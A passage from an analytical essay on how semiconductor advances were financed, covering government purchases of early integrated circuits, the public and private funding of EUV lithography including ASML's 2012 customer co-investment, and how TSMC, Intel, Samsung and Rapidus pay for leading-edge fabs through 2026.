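Others put more weight on work inside the companies. Berlin names Philip Seidenberg as an exception among historians of the industry because he traces its progress to forces within firms and their laboratories. Langlois agrees that government purchases were valuable, but thinks the planar process was arguably a more important breakthrough than the integrated circuit. Fairchild, a private start-up, developed this method of building up a chip in flat layers to make better transistors. Langlois also argues that computers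 soon replaced the government as the main force behind chip technology.

The transistor's history partly supports the second group. AT&T's Bell Labs invented it in 1947 to improve the telephone network, and Slomovic finds no evidence that the prospect of military sales played a significant part. The telephone system was a large enough customer to justify the research. Texas Instruments also saw commercial uses for integrated circuits from the beginning.

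Commercial buyers would very likely have come eventually, even without military and space orders, because computer makers had the same trouble as the Air Force with wiring thousands of parts together. The disagreement is about how long they would have waited.

The learning curve gives a crude estimate of how much government purchases sped up the industry. Up to the end of 1964, customers other than the government bought $7 million of the $61 million of circuits shipped, or about a ninth. If they had bought the same circuits and the government had bought none, total production would have been about three doublings lower. With costs falling 25% per doubling, each circuit would have cost about 2.4 times as much. Prices were falling by about 45% a year then, so the industry would have been roughly a year and a half behind. Using Electronics World's lower figure for the military share in 1964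 reduces the delay to about a year.

The true delay would probably have been longer. Few commercial customers were buying at $20, and fewer would have bought at nearly $50, so production would have grown more slowly and costs would have stayed high. Companies would also have had less reason to spend $100 million on research. But Fairchild showed that a manufacturer could attract customers by cutting prices ahead of demand, and some of the fall in cost didn't depend on volume. A delay of two to five years seems plausible, but the evidence is too weak to rule out a shorter or longer one.

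Few other customers could have taken the government's place. Hearing aids were the most important consumer use of integrated circuits in 1965, because their buyers would pay for a tiny device. Zenith's model weighed a quarter of an ounce with its battery. But all consumer products together accounted for less than 2% of integrated circuit sales in 1964, or under $1 million. Hearing-aid users valued the circuits highly, much as the Air Force did, but the hearing-aid market was far too small to support an industry.

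### The handover to computer makers

In 1964 a start-up called Scientific Data Systems shipped the SDS 92, the first commercial computer with integrated circuits. RCA bought about half a million dollars' worth of circuits from outside suppliers for its Spectra 70 computers. In 1960 IBM was the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company, but it decided against integrated circuits for its System/360 computers and made its own hybrid circuits, which combined separately made parts in one package. It didn't ship a computer with integrated circuits until 1969.

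The biggest commercial customer therefore held back while the government was buying most of the output, and the market grew without it. In 1967 private customers bought more integrated circuits than the government for the first time. Texas Instruments' figures for all semiconductors show the same change. Military and aerospace equipment accounted for 50% of US sales in 1960 and computers for 30%, but by 1968 each accounted for 35%.

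Unlike the government, computer makers could keep buying more circuits as prices fell. The Air Force needed a certain number of missiles, and cheaper circuits gave it little reason to order more. But cheaper circuits made computers cheaper, so more organisations could afford them. Langlois describes a cycle in which falling chip prices increased demand for computers, and that demand lowered chip prices further.

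The military was the integrated circuit industry's main customer for only five years, from 1962 to 1966. After that, sales growth came mostly from computers and other commercial products, and by 1978 the government's share of sales had fallen to about 10%. Chipmakers designed their products for commercial customers, and the military had so much trouble getting the chips it wanted that it launched its own research programme, VHSIC, in 1979.

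## Who paid for extreme ultraviolet lithography?

Governments paid for most of the early laboratory work on EUV. Chipmakers then hired US government laboratories to build a prototype, and in 2012 three of them pledged research money to ASML. But ASML paid most of the cost from profits on older machines, which it sold to nearly every large chipmaker.

### Why the machine was hard to build

Earlier lithography machines print with deep-ultraviolet light, at wavelengths down to 193 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength about fourteen times shorter, and both air and glass absorb it, so an EUV machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70% of EUV light, so about 3% is left after ten of them (0.7^10 ≈ 0.03).

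The light source has to be extremely bright to make up for this loss. VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, describes how ASML uses powerful lasers to vaporise 50,000 tiny drops of tin every second. The mirrors and the mask (the plate that carries the circuit pattern) also have to stay almost perfectly clean. In Sandia Lab News' *Innovation and teamwork in the great technical unknown*, the engineer Lennie Klebanoff compares protecting the mask to keeping anything larger than a basketball off the continental United States.

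A dim source also makes the machine slow, because each wafer needs a longer exposure. VerWey cites an ASML estimate that a 7-nanometre chip takes 9 lithography steps with EUV and 34 with deep-ultraviolet light. ASML's best deep-ultraviolet machine in 2013 could process about 250 wafers an hour, so 34 steps would take 34 ÷ 250 ≈ 0.14 machine-hours per wafer. An EUV machine could do its 9 steps in the same time at about 66 wafers an hour. But it costs at least twice as much, so it would need to process about 130 an hour to match the deep-ultraviolet machine on equipment cost. Fewer steps also save money on masks and materials, so the actual break-even speed is lower. Early in 2013, according to Silicon Semiconductor, ASML had a stable source of 40 watts and needed 105 for production.

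### The public laboratories

US researchers began testing extreme ultraviolet light in 1981, for microscopes and telescopes. Hiroo Kinoshita of NTT, the Japanese telephone company, began considering it for making chips in 1984. When he presented his first results in 1986, his audience seemed unwilling to believe them. That year, researchers at AT&T's Bell Labs asked the US government for support, and the reviewers replied that silicon chips would never need features as small as 0.1 micron (100 nanometres).

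Government laboratories took up the idea anyway. In 1988 researchers from the laser fusion programme at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, proposed a complete system. Sandia, another weapons laboratory, demonstrated one with Bell Labs in the early 1990s. The US Department of Energy, which owns Livermore and Sandia, funded a national EUV programme from 1994.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, also ran a lithography programme from 1991 to 2005 and by its own estimate spent $1 billion on it. Only some of that was for EUV, because the agency supported several competing methods. For years the favourite was X-ray lithography, which used even shorter wavelengths. It had cost about $1 billion over 15 years by 1997, according to Solid State Technology's *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (1997), and it never became a production technology. A fair estimate of the cost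 of finding a successor to deep-ultraviolet light would include some of that money.

Japan and Europe started their own joint EUV programmes in 1998, with direct support from the Japanese government and the European Commission. By then the US Department of Energy had stopped funding its national programme during wider budget cuts, and Congress had declined to pay for a new one, even though the research was about to become much more expensive.

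### EUV LLC

Intel approved $200 million for its own EUV research in 1992, and in 1996 it began paying to keep the government researchers together. In 1997 it set up a company called EUV LLC with two competitors, AMD and Motorola. Micron and Infineon joined in 2000 and IBM in 2001, according to Intel's *Partners Unveil First Extreme Ultraviolet Chip-Making Machine* (2001).

EUV LLC agreed to pay the laboratories $250 million over three years, which covered all of their EUV costs. Sandia and Lawrence Livermore would each receive 45% and Lawrence Berkeley 10%. New members had to contribute at least $5 million. The work took longer than planned, but Sandia Lab News' *Extreme excitement* gives the same $250 million total for 1997 to 2002. Sandia's later retrospective puts the programme at $300 million, so the final bill may have been higher.

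This was a research contract, and the members would have lost their money if EUV had failed. In return they got the rights to the inventions. They also expected whoever built the production machines to deliver the first ones only to them. Federico Peña, the energy secretary, admitted that taxpayers, by contrast, would see no direct return on the millions they had spent before 1997, although the Department of Energy could use the technology for defence without paying royalties.

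The members made chips, so they still needed a company to turn the prototype into a product. Nikon and Canon of Japan were obvious candidates, but the US government would not let EUV LLC license Japanese suppliers. The government accepted ASML with conditions, and when ASML joined the research effort in 1999, it promised to build a factory in the United States and to buy 55% of the parts for its EUV machines from US suppliers.

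The laboratories completed a full-scale prototype in 2001. VerWey describes EUV as "largely funded by Intel", which is fair for these years but much less accurate for the next two decades.

### ASML on its own

In 2001 ASML gave a small group modest resources to build its own EUV prototype. It shipped two prototypes in 2006, to research centres in Belgium and New York State, and the New York centre made the first full-field EUV test chips in 2008. According to ASML's *Making EUV*, the first pre-production machine went to a Samsung research facility in 2010.

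Chipmakers kept helping in smaller ways. Intel put $20 million into the light-source maker Cymer and bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds in 2003, partly to keep Nikon committed to EUV. Nikon gave up on EUV in 2011, two years after Canon. Suppliers had quoted $15 million to $20 million per machine in 2001, but the one ASML shipped in 2010 cost $120 million.

### The 2012 co-investment programme

In July 2012 ASML (2012) invited its largest customers to buy its shares and contribute to its research. Intel, TSMC and Samsung accepted. ASML's *Annual Report 2013* gives the division of the research money:

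| Customer | Stake in ASML | Paid for shares | Pledged for EUV | Pledged for 450 mm wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 15% | €2.51 billion | €276 million | €553 million |
| TSMC | 5% | €0.84 billion | €276 million | – |
| Samsung | 3% | €0.50 billion | €276 million | – |
| Total | 23% | €3.85 billion | €828 million | €553 million |

The customers were due to pay the research money between 2013 and 2017. Two-fifths of it was for developing machines that could handle wafers 450 millimetres across instead of 300. ASML paused that work in November 2013.

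None of the €3.85 billion that the three customers paid for ASML shares went to research, because ASML passed all of it on to its other shareholders (ASML, 2012). For every 100 shares, an existing shareholder received €918 and kept 77 shares, as if ASML had bought back the other 23 at €39.91 each, the same price the customers paid. The total number of shares did not change.

People who describe the programme often add the two sums together. VerWey, for example, writes that Intel committed $4 billion and the other two $1 billion each to fund EUV when ASML was short of cash. Those figures include the share money, and ASML does not seem to have been short of cash. It earned €1.47 billion in 2011 and ended that year with €2.7 billion in cash, and a company that badly needed money would have been unlikely to pay out €3.85 billion.

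ASML's chief executive, Eric Meurice, said the investing customers would get no privileges "except that their investment is compensated by the equity", according to *Intel cash to speed extreme UV litho deployment* (2012), a report on the optics.org news site. If the research succeeded, ASML would become more valuable, and so would the customers' shares.

In December 2013 ASML's shares never closed below €63.87 in Amsterdam, 60% above the price the customers had paid. That gave the customers a paper gain of about €2.3 billion, well over the €1.38 billion they had pledged for research. The gain could have disappeared before they were free to sell, and if the shares had fallen below the purchase price, they would have taken a loss on top of their research payments. In hindsight, though, the gain more than covered those payments. The shareholders who had given up 23% of the company missed out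 on it.

ASML gave its customers very little control. They could vote their shares only on exceptional matters, such as the company's dissolution, a very large share issue or a merger that would change the nature of the company. For six years, none of them could own more than 19.9% of ASML without its consent, and they generally couldn't sell their shares for the first two and a half years. After that, Intel could sell at most 4% of ASML on the stock exchange in any six months, and the limits for TSMC and Samsung were lower.

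ASML also kept sole control of the research and owned everything it invented. Any chipmaker could buy the resulting machines, including companies that had paid nothing. EUV LLC's members, by contrast, had expected to get machines before other chipmakers.

The pledges were firm. If ASML abandoned a project, it and Intel could agree on another use for the money. If they failed to agree, ASML could still bill Intel in any year when ASML's total research spending passed a set minimum. Intel had also committed to order machines in advance. It probably would not have accepted these terms if it could easily have replaced ASML as a supplier.

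ASML spent about €5.4 billion on research from 2013 to 2017. The three customers' share was therefore

- for all the pledges: 1.38 ÷ 5.4 ≈ 26%
- for the EUV pledges alone: 0.83 ÷ 5.4 ≈ 15%

The second figure understates the customers' share of EUV research, because ASML was also improving its older machines and developing measurement tools and software. If EUV took 40% to 60% of the research budget, the customers covered 26% to 38% of its cost in those five years. The 40% to 60% range is a guess, since ASML's published totals don't separate EUV.

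Much less of the customers' money appeared in ASML's income at first. In 2013, ASML recorded €64.4 million from them, about 7% of the €882 million it spent on research that year. It expected about 7% again for the first quarter of 2014. The customers may still have paid in full, since the pledges ran for five years and accounting rules affect when a company records such payments, but these figures make 26% look like the upper end of what they contributed.

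Some of the EUV money was for a later generation of machines than the first to reach the market. Meurice said Intel's contribution wouldn't affect short-term development and was for "the 2018 version", with a stronger light source and larger optics. In the meantime, ASML would have to get the first production machines working largely with its own money.

### What paid for the rest

ASML's older machines made that possible. In 2013 ASML recorded sales of 77 immersion machines, its most advanced deep-ultraviolet type, and one EUV machine. Its gross profit, which is revenue minus the cost of making and servicing the machines, was €2.18 billion, almost two and a half times its research budget. None of this profit came from EUV, and ASML warned investors that the first series of EUV machines would make no profit.

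In 2013, ASML's customers included the ten chipmakers that spent the most on factories and equipment, as well as many smaller ones. They helped pay for EUV through the ordinary profit margin on machines they needed anyway, whether or not they planned to use EUV. Those machines printed chips for computers, phones and most other electronics, so this part of the funding depended on demand for electronics in general.

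ASML's shareholders also paid through its 2013 purchase of Cymer, which followed years of delays with the light source. The deal was worth $2.5 billion when ASML announced it in October 2012, and €3.1 billion ($4.0 billion) when it closed the following May. ASML paid partly in its own shares, which had risen in between. Only part of the price should count as an EUV development cost, because Cymer also had a profitable business making light sources for older machines.

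In 2016 ASML funded its mirror supplier, the German company Zeiss, in roughly the way Intel, TSMC and Samsung had funded ASML. It paid €1 billion for 24.9% of Zeiss's chip-equipment subsidiary and promised about €760 million more over six years for research, equipment and other costs. The money was for the next generation of EUV optics.

Direct public subsidies were small by this stage. In 2013 ASML and several Dutch public bodies planned an institute in Amsterdam to study the physics of EUV light, among other things. NWO-I's *ASML, FOM/NWO and UvA/VU plan to establish Institute for Nanolithography* (2013) lists about €30 million from ASML over ten years, €25 million from two national research bodies, €12.5 million from two universities and €5 million from the city. By November the partners had guaranteed about €95 million for the decade, according to NWO-I's *Advanced Research Center for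 Nanolithography starts on 1 January 2014* (2013). ASML spent more than this ten-year total on its own research every six weeks. It also received some public support through credits, which it deducts from the research spending it publishes.

### How much EUV cost in total

Nobody has published a full account of what EUV cost to develop. techovedas' *The $300M Question* repeats a figure of more than $9 billion without showing how it was calculated. Adding up the EUV portions of ASML's research budget and the other known programmes gives a rough total up to the end of 2018, just before the first products, but the size of each portion is an assumption.

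| Source of spending | All spending | Assumed EUV share | EUV cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML, 2001–2012 | About €5 billion | 20–30% | $1.2–1.8 billion |
| ASML, 2013–2018 | About €7 billion | 40–60% | $3.4–5.0 billion |
| EUV LLC and Intel's 1992 budget | $0.45 billion | 100% | $0.45 billion |
| DARPA lithography programme | $1 billion | 25–50% | $0.25–0.5 billion |
| Nikon, Canon, suppliers, Japanese and European programmes | Unknown | – | Perhaps $0.5–2 billion |

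At $1.20 to the euro, the total is roughly $6 billion to $10 billion. The $9 billion figure is plausible, but towards the high end. The table leaves out the purchase of Cymer and what chipmakers spent learning to use the machines, and its figures are not adjusted for inflation.

Chipmakers' direct payments are easier to add up. EUV LLC's $250 million, Intel's $200 million and about $1 billion in EUV pledges from 2012 come to about $1.45 billion, or between 15% and 24% of the total. Intel's share was at most about $0.8 billion, even if all of EUV LLC's spending is counted as Intel's.

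### Thirteen years late

In April 2001 Intel expected processors made with EUV in 2005 or 2006. The first commercial products came from Samsung and TSMC in 2019. Earlier and later forecasts were also far too optimistic:

| Year of forecast | Forecast | Years expected | Years it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Gordon Moore: ready to install in 2007 | 10 | 22 |
| 2001 | Intel: processors in 2005 or 2006 | 4–5 | 18 |
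| 2012 | Eric Meurice: large-scale production by 2014 | 2 | 7 |

Pre-production machines were already running in customers' laboratories in 2012, but the remaining work took more than three times as long as ASML's chief executive then expected.

The sceptics were wrong too. A keynote speaker at a 2005 conference predicted that "no one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV". At the time, the light source was too weak and wore out too quickly, the mirrors didn't last, nobody could reliably make masks without defects, and chipmakers needed better light-sensitive coatings for the wafers.

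There is a decent case that more money would have shortened the delay in the early 2000s. Companies cut their research budgets when chip sales collapsed after the 2000 boom, and ASML had only a small team on EUV. But the former head of EUV LLC thinks shutting out Japanese suppliers prevented strong competition, which a larger budget alone would not have fixed.

But chipmakers had a reason not to spend more on EUV, because engineers kept finding ways to print smaller features with deep-ultraviolet light. Intel could have afforded a larger programme, and VerWey quotes a description of its spending as "what felt like infinite money for solving an impossible problem". Other companies were less willing to pay for a machine they might not need for another ten years.

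By 2012 money was clearly not the main limit on EUV. ASML was profitable enough to return billions to shareholders, and expected to need 1,000 to 1,200 more engineers. Its finance chief, Peter Wennink, warned that developing EUV and larger wafers at the same time would strain its resources. The hardest remaining problem was the light source, and engineers had to run long tests on each improvement before they could see what failed next. Buying Cymer probably helped because it put the people building the source in the same company as those building the machine.

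Intel and ASML hoped that the 2012 programme would bring the new equipment forward by up to two years. That seems a reasonable guess at what extra money could achieve at that stage. Larger and steadier funding between 1997 and 2006 might have saved a few more years, but it probably could not have produced chips by 2006.

### Who pays for EUV now

EUV has since become very profitable. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* gives sales of €32.7 billion, a gross margin of 52.8% and research spending of €4.7 billion. Gross profit was about 3.7 times that spending, and ASML returned €8.5 billion to shareholders that year, nearly twice what it spent on research. ASML no longer needs its customers to contribute separately.

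ASML depends heavily on a few customers. It shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and only a handful of companies make chips that require them. Makers of logic chips, such as processors, accounted for 66% of ASML's machine sales that year, and makers of memory chips for the other 34%. In the first quarter of 2026, heise online's *Lithography systems* reports, South Korea provided 45% of ASML's revenue. Samsung and SK Hynix, the two big Korean memory makers, probably accounted for nearly all of it. One quarter may not be typical, because each machine costs so much that a few deliveries change the percentages. Still, losing either company would hurt ASML badly, and neither could buy EUV machines from anyone else.

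The newest machines, the High-NA models, have even fewer buyers. They use the same wavelength as ordinary EUV but collect light over a wider angle, and are most likely what became of Meurice's "2018 version". Intel received the first commercial system in 2024. *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker* (Huang, 2026) reports that, as of September 2026, ten systems were running at four customers and three more were on their way. At more than $350 million each, those thirteen machines are worth over $4.5 billion.

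Intel is again the anchor buyer, this time for High-NA EUV machines. In July, ASML confirmed that Intel was the first company to ship a high-volume logic product made with High-NA (Chen, 2026, *Intel qualifies High-NA EUV for Panther Lake*). By September, Intel had run more than a million wafers through the machines, about three-quarters of the world total, according to Amir (2026) in *Intel says it has already passed a million High-NA EUV wafers*. That number overstates commercial use because it includes machine testing and research, and Intel uses High-NA for only some layers of its Panther Lake processors, according to Evertiq's *Intel Foundry and ASML report High NA EUV production milestone* (2026).

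Other chipmakers have been more cautious. SK Hynix installed a High-NA system in 2025, and Samsung and TSMC have now committed to using High-NA in manufacturing, according to Leong (2026), in *ASML, TSMC, And Samsung Team Up To Solve Next-Gen Chip Bottleneck*. Huang thinks the pace now depends on whether chipmakers can justify the extra cost. Intel found that its High-NA products performed as well as or better than products with the same circuits printed on ordinary EUV machines, according to 황 (2026), in *인텔·ASML, 하이 NA EUV 양산 확대⋯웨이퍼 100만장 적용*. Chipmakers might hesitate because they could still use the cheaper machine for those layers.

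The US government has started paying for EUV research again. xLight, a Californian start-up chaired by Intel's former chief executive Pat Gelsinger, wants to replace the tin drops with a free-electron laser, which produces light from a beam of fast electrons. In December 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, announced a preliminary agreement to give xLight up to $150 million in exchange for $150 million of its shares. The stake could make the government the company's largest shareholder, according to Bowden's *Semiconductor Company xLight to Receive $150M in Federal Incentives* (2025). The final award followed in June 2026 (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight*, 2026).

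The shares would give taxpayers a chance at the direct return that Peña could not offer them in 1997. But $150 million would cover only about ten days of ASML's research spending. xLight was also in talks in June to raise $350 million from private investors, according to *xLight EUV bet* (Dina, 2026). The first version of its laser would supply light to ASML's existing machines, so ASML could become its main partner or customer, although Dina presents xLight as a challenge to ASML's monopoly. xLight plans to begin using its prototype in 2028.

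## Who carries the cost of leading-edge chip factories?

Chipmakers that buy EUV machines must also pay for the rest of the fab. TSMC does this almost entirely from its profits. Intel's foundry business loses money, and in 2025 the company warned that it might stop developing new nodes unless it found a large outside customer. Memory makers have found AI and cloud companies willing to pay deposits on chips years in advance.

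### How TSMC pays for a new node

A foundry spends money for years developing a new node's process, then building and equipping a fab, before it sells any wafers. Most of the money usually comes from profits on older nodes, whose fabs keep producing long after the foundry has paid for them. Customers can also prepay to reserve capacity. A promise to buy a certain volume brings in no cash by itself, but makes it safer for the foundry to borrow or spend its own money. Governments may add grants, cheap loans and tax credits if the foundry builds where they want it to.

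TSMC relied very little on outside money in 2025. The figures below come from its 2025 accounts, converted at about NT$31 to the dollar.

| TSMC's cash in 2025 | NT$ billion | US$ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Received from ordinary business, after paying for research | 2,275 | 73 |
| Received in government grants for fabs and equipment | 76 | 2.5 |
| Borrowed, minus repayments | 41 | 1.3 |
| Spent on fabs and equipment | 1,272 | 41 |
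| Paid out in dividends | 467 | 15 |

Money from ordinary business covered the research, the fabs and the dividends, with about $17 billion left over. Government grants equaled 6% of spending on fabs and equipment, and net borrowing equaled 3%.

In the past, TSMC has taken deposits from customers to reserve capacity, but they probably added little in 2025. The two balance-sheet lines where such deposits would normally appear fell by a combined NT$78 billion that year. This is only indirect evidence, because both lines include other items.

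TSMC spent NT$246 billion ($7.9 billion) on research, or 6.5% of revenue, and plans to spend about 7% in 2026, according to its annual report. That is closer to a frontier research cost than the $41 billion it spent on fabs and equipment, because much of that money bought more capacity for chips TSMC could already make. But a foundry needs a fab to produce chips on a new node, so it has to be able to pay for both the research and the fab.

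Customers on older nodes pay for most of the cost of leading-edge factories. In the third quarter of 2026, the new 2-nanometre process brought in 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue, compared with 33% for 3 nanometres and 28% for 5 nanometres, according to 金融界's *台积电第三季度净利润创新高，2026年全年美元营收同比增速预期上调至约44%* (2026). TSMC's customers are also paying more. Its gross margin rose from 56% in 2024 to 60% in 2025, and in July TSMC (2026) forecast 65% to 67% for the third quarter. At this year's expected sales, each percentage point of margin is worth about $1.8 billion a year.

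### Building before the orders arrive

TSMC raised its 2026 spending plan in April and again in July. In April it expected to spend close to $56 billion on factories and equipment, the top of its earlier range, according to techsoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. In July it raised the range to between $60 billion and $64 billion, which S&P Global (2026) attributes to faster investment in 2-nanometre production and advanced packaging (joining several chips into one unit). Morningstar says the increase was a response to large cloud companies raising their 2027 budgets. In October TSMC raised its sales growth forecast again, to 44%, but left the spending plan unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Planned spending is now about 35% of expected sales.

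The cloud companies can cut their budgets much faster than TSMC can cancel a half-built fab. Building and equipping a fab takes years, and most of its costs are fixed. TSMC warns investors that its results will suffer if it adds capacity and the demand doesn't appear.

TSMC could survive a fairly bad mistake, though. If its sales had been 30% lower in 2025 and only half of its manufacturing costs had fallen with output, its gross profit would have dropped by 40%. It would probably still have had enough cash to pay for that year's fabs. It also had NT$3.1 trillion (about $97 billion) in the bank in mid-2026, enough for a year and a half of spending at the current rate.

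No other foundry is in this position. Focus Taiwan reports that TSMC had 69.9% of the foundry market in 2025 and Samsung, in second place, had 7.2%. Samsung's total foundry sales of $12.6 billion were less than a third of what TSMC spent on fabs and equipment.

### From Apple to Nvidia

TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025, but ten of those customers provided 78% of its revenue.

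| Year | Largest customer | Second largest | Ten largest together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 25% | 11% | 70% |
| 2024 | 22% | 12% | 76% |
| 2025 | 19% | 17% | 78% |

TSMC's largest customer's share has fallen while the combined share of its top ten has grown, so it now depends less on any one company and more on a small group.

TSMC doesn't name its customers in these figures, but Apple was almost certainly the largest until 2025, and it was usually the anchor buyer for new nodes. TSMC began making iPhone processors in 2014, and Apple was among the first to sell products with chips made at 7 nanometres in 2018, 5 nanometres in 2020 and 3 nanometres in 2023. Because Apple launches new phones every autumn and sells them in large numbers, TSMC could plan a new fab around a large order with a predictable date.

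Phone processors also suit a new process because they are small. Early wafers have many defects, and a larger chip is more likely to contain one. If defects fall at random, then

share of chips without a defect = e^(−*D* × *A*)

where *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the area of the chip. A phone processor measures about 1 square centimetre and a large AI chip about 8. With 0.5 defects per square centimetre, 61% of the phone chips would be perfect but only 2% of the AI chips. With 0.1, the figures would be 90% and 45%. The defect rates are illustrative, and designers can rescue many large chips by switching off the damaged parts, but it is still much cheaper to learn on small ones.

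Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, usually adopted TSMC's new processes later than Apple. Its main AI chips of 2022 and 2024 used versions of the 5-nanometre process that Apple had first used in 2020. Apple's orders helped TSMC get through the early production problems, and Nvidia bought large volumes once the process worked.

In 2025 Nvidia overtook Apple as TSMC's largest customer. TSMC's revenue from "Customer A" more than doubled, from NT$352 billion to NT$727 billion, while revenue from "Customer B" rose only 3%, to NT$645 billion. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said his company is now TSMC's top customer, according to a Taiwan News report that user nl (2026) posted on the SemiWiki forum. If Nvidia is Customer A, it accounted for 41% of TSMC's revenue growth that year. Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Surpasses Apple to Become TSMC's Largest Customer Amid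 AI Boom* gives a forecast that the two companies' combined share will reach 40%.

The first customers for a new node have also become more varied. techsoda reports that AMD planned to make its Venice server processor at 2 nanometres, and cites Taiwan's Economic Daily as saying that Intel had also become a 2-nanometre customer. TSMC can now start a node with several large buyers, so it would lose less if Apple changed its plans.

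TSMC says that selling to a variety of markets keeps its fabs busy and its profits high enough to invest. But in the third quarter of 2026, 68% of its revenue came from high-performance computing and 21% from smartphones. High-performance computing includes ordinary PC and server processors as well as AI chips, so AI's share of revenue is somewhat lower than 68%. Still, a fall in AI spending would hit several of TSMC's largest customers at once, so having 534 customers would give it little protection.

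### Intel's search for a customer

For decades Intel paid for new nodes with profits from its own processors. As it lost sales to competitors and nodes became more expensive, those processors no longer filled enough fabs to justify the cost, so Intel began offering to make chips for other companies. Its newest node in production is 18A, and the next is 14A.

In July 2025 Intel warned in a quarterly filing that it might pause or abandon 14A and later nodes if it could not win a significant outside customer. Suppose a node costs $30 billion for research and fabs, and each wafer earns $15,000 more than it costs to make. Intel would have to sell 2 million wafers to break even. If its own processors needed 1.4 million, one outside customer ordering 600,000 would make up the difference, but ten small customers ordering 20,000 each would leave Intel 400,000 wafers short.

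Such a customer is hard to win, because chip designers must choose a process years before they can buy anything made with it. They lay out a chip to the foundry's design rules, test samples and correct the design, and they would have to redo much of that work if they moved to another foundry. A designer that doubts 14A will exist has good reason to choose TSMC, and losing that customer makes 14A less likely to exist.

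Nvidia agreed to buy $5 billion of Intel's shares in September 2025, as part of a plan to develop processors together. The deal gave Intel cash, but Nvidia did not commit to making its own chips in Intel's fabs.

The first named project for 14A came in April 2026, when Tesla and Intel announced that Terafab, a planned giant chip factory, would use the process. Naming a specific project was a stronger sign than general interest, but a firm order would also set how many wafers the customer must buy and what it owes if it backs out.

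In July Intel committed to volume production of 14A in 2028 (Shilov, 2026, *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028*). Besides new customers, Intel's own need for capacity may have been a reason. Its sales were 25% higher than a year earlier, and it had run out of capacity after cancelling fabs in three countries (James, 2026, *Intel's fab roadmap examined*). The more wafers Intel needs for its own processors, the fewer it must sell to others to break even.

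Much of the outside interest in Intel's 14A process was still tentative. TechSpot's *Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia, and Qualcomm are all reportedly* (2026) lists eight companies said in September to be evaluating it. A chip designer can evaluate a process at little cost, and large ones do so partly to get better terms from TSMC. Hsiao's *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (2026) says that in October Intel had still not finished work on its programmes for outside customers, and that its foundry business reported a loss of $1.9 billion.

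Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, announced a signed customer on November 18, but for the current generation. Rojas (2026) reports in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* that the customer, whom Tan did not name, will use an improved version of 18A called 18A-P. According to 박 (2026) in *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?*, the effect on Intel's revenue is hard to judge because Intel gave no contract value, volume or production date. Microsoft signed a separate deal with Intel the same day that includes packaging, which brings in revenue but doesn't fill a 14A fab.

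At the beginning of December, Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, said that some foundry customers were considering buying Intel shares (EconoTimes, *Intel CFO Says Foundry Clients Are Considering Equity Investments*, 2026). Customers were also considering prepayments, and Intel plans to spend more on capacity (Shilov, *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals*, 2026). Such deals would resemble ASML's 2012 co-investment programme, except that ASML was already profitable and its customers had no alternative supplier. Intel says it doesn't need to raise money. It would probably benefit more from the signal of customer commitment than from the funds, since a customer that has paid in advance is much less likely to leave.

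Intel therefore seems to have committed to 14A based more on its own needs and expected orders than on signed orders. If the expected orders don't come, Intel will bear most of the loss, because the companies evaluating 14A can still go to TSMC.

Samsung got a firmer commitment for its new fab in Taylor, Texas, which it had delayed for lack of customers. In July 2025 it signed a $16.5 billion contract that runs until 2033, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the fab would make Tesla's next-generation AI chip. One buyer gave Samsung a use for the fab, but Samsung still has to finish it and get the process working before it can earn most of that money.

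### Governments as a substitute for customers

The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside money to bring chip manufacturing to the United States. Intel was due to receive more than any other company, but in August 2025 the government agreed to take shares in return for the money it had not yet paid. The government invested $8.9 billion for a stake of about 10%. Of that, $5.7 billion came from Intel's unpaid CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the military. Intel had already received $2.2 billion in grants, so government funding totalled $11.1 billion.

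The government had already promised almost all of this money. Intel got it sooner and with fewer conditions, and its other shareholders gave up a tenth of the company. The $8.9 billion would cover about fourteen months of the foundry business's losses at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. The government also received the right to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share, but only if Intel gave up majority ownership of its foundry business. This discourages Intel from selling the fabs but doesn't bring in orders to fill them.

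Grants would cover at most about 2.5% of the $265 billion TSMC now intends to invest in Arizona. Its subsidiary there can receive up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans. The grants may have affected where TSMC built its first Arizona fabs, but they can't explain how it pays for new nodes. Germany promised up to €5 billion for a TSMC fab in Dresden, about half the cost, but that fab will make older types of chip.

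Tax credits could matter more than grants. In 2025 the United States raised its tax credit for chip factories from 25% to 35% of qualifying spending. A company that builds a $25 billion factory could get back up to $8.75 billion if all of its costs qualified. Any company that builds in time can claim the credit, but it must first find the money to build.

Japan has gone furthest in paying for a leading-edge fab before the fab has customers. When Rapidus was set up in 2022, Japan had made no leading-edge processors for many years. The company plans to start mass production at 2 nanometres in 2027. Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony and NTT, put up ¥7.3 billion to start it. By 2025 the government had promised about ¥1.7 trillion, more than 200 times as much, and in November of that year it set out plans to raise the total to about ¥2.9 trillion (nearly $20 billion). Private investors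 have added more since, but the state remains the main source of money.

Toyota, Sony and NTT use large numbers of chips, so their small first contribution to Rapidus suggests that they wanted a Japanese supplier but would not take much of the risk. At the end of 2025, the chip designers that had publicly agreed to work with Rapidus were mostly small companies such as Tenstorrent, an AI chip start-up. None of them was likely to fill a fab alone.

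The Air Force and NASA bought early integrated circuits because they needed them, whereas Japan is funding Rapidus to develop the ability to make chips that others will have to buy. A government can keep a fab open for years with such funding, but it can't easily supply the steady production that a new process needs in order to improve.

### Memory makers ask for deposits

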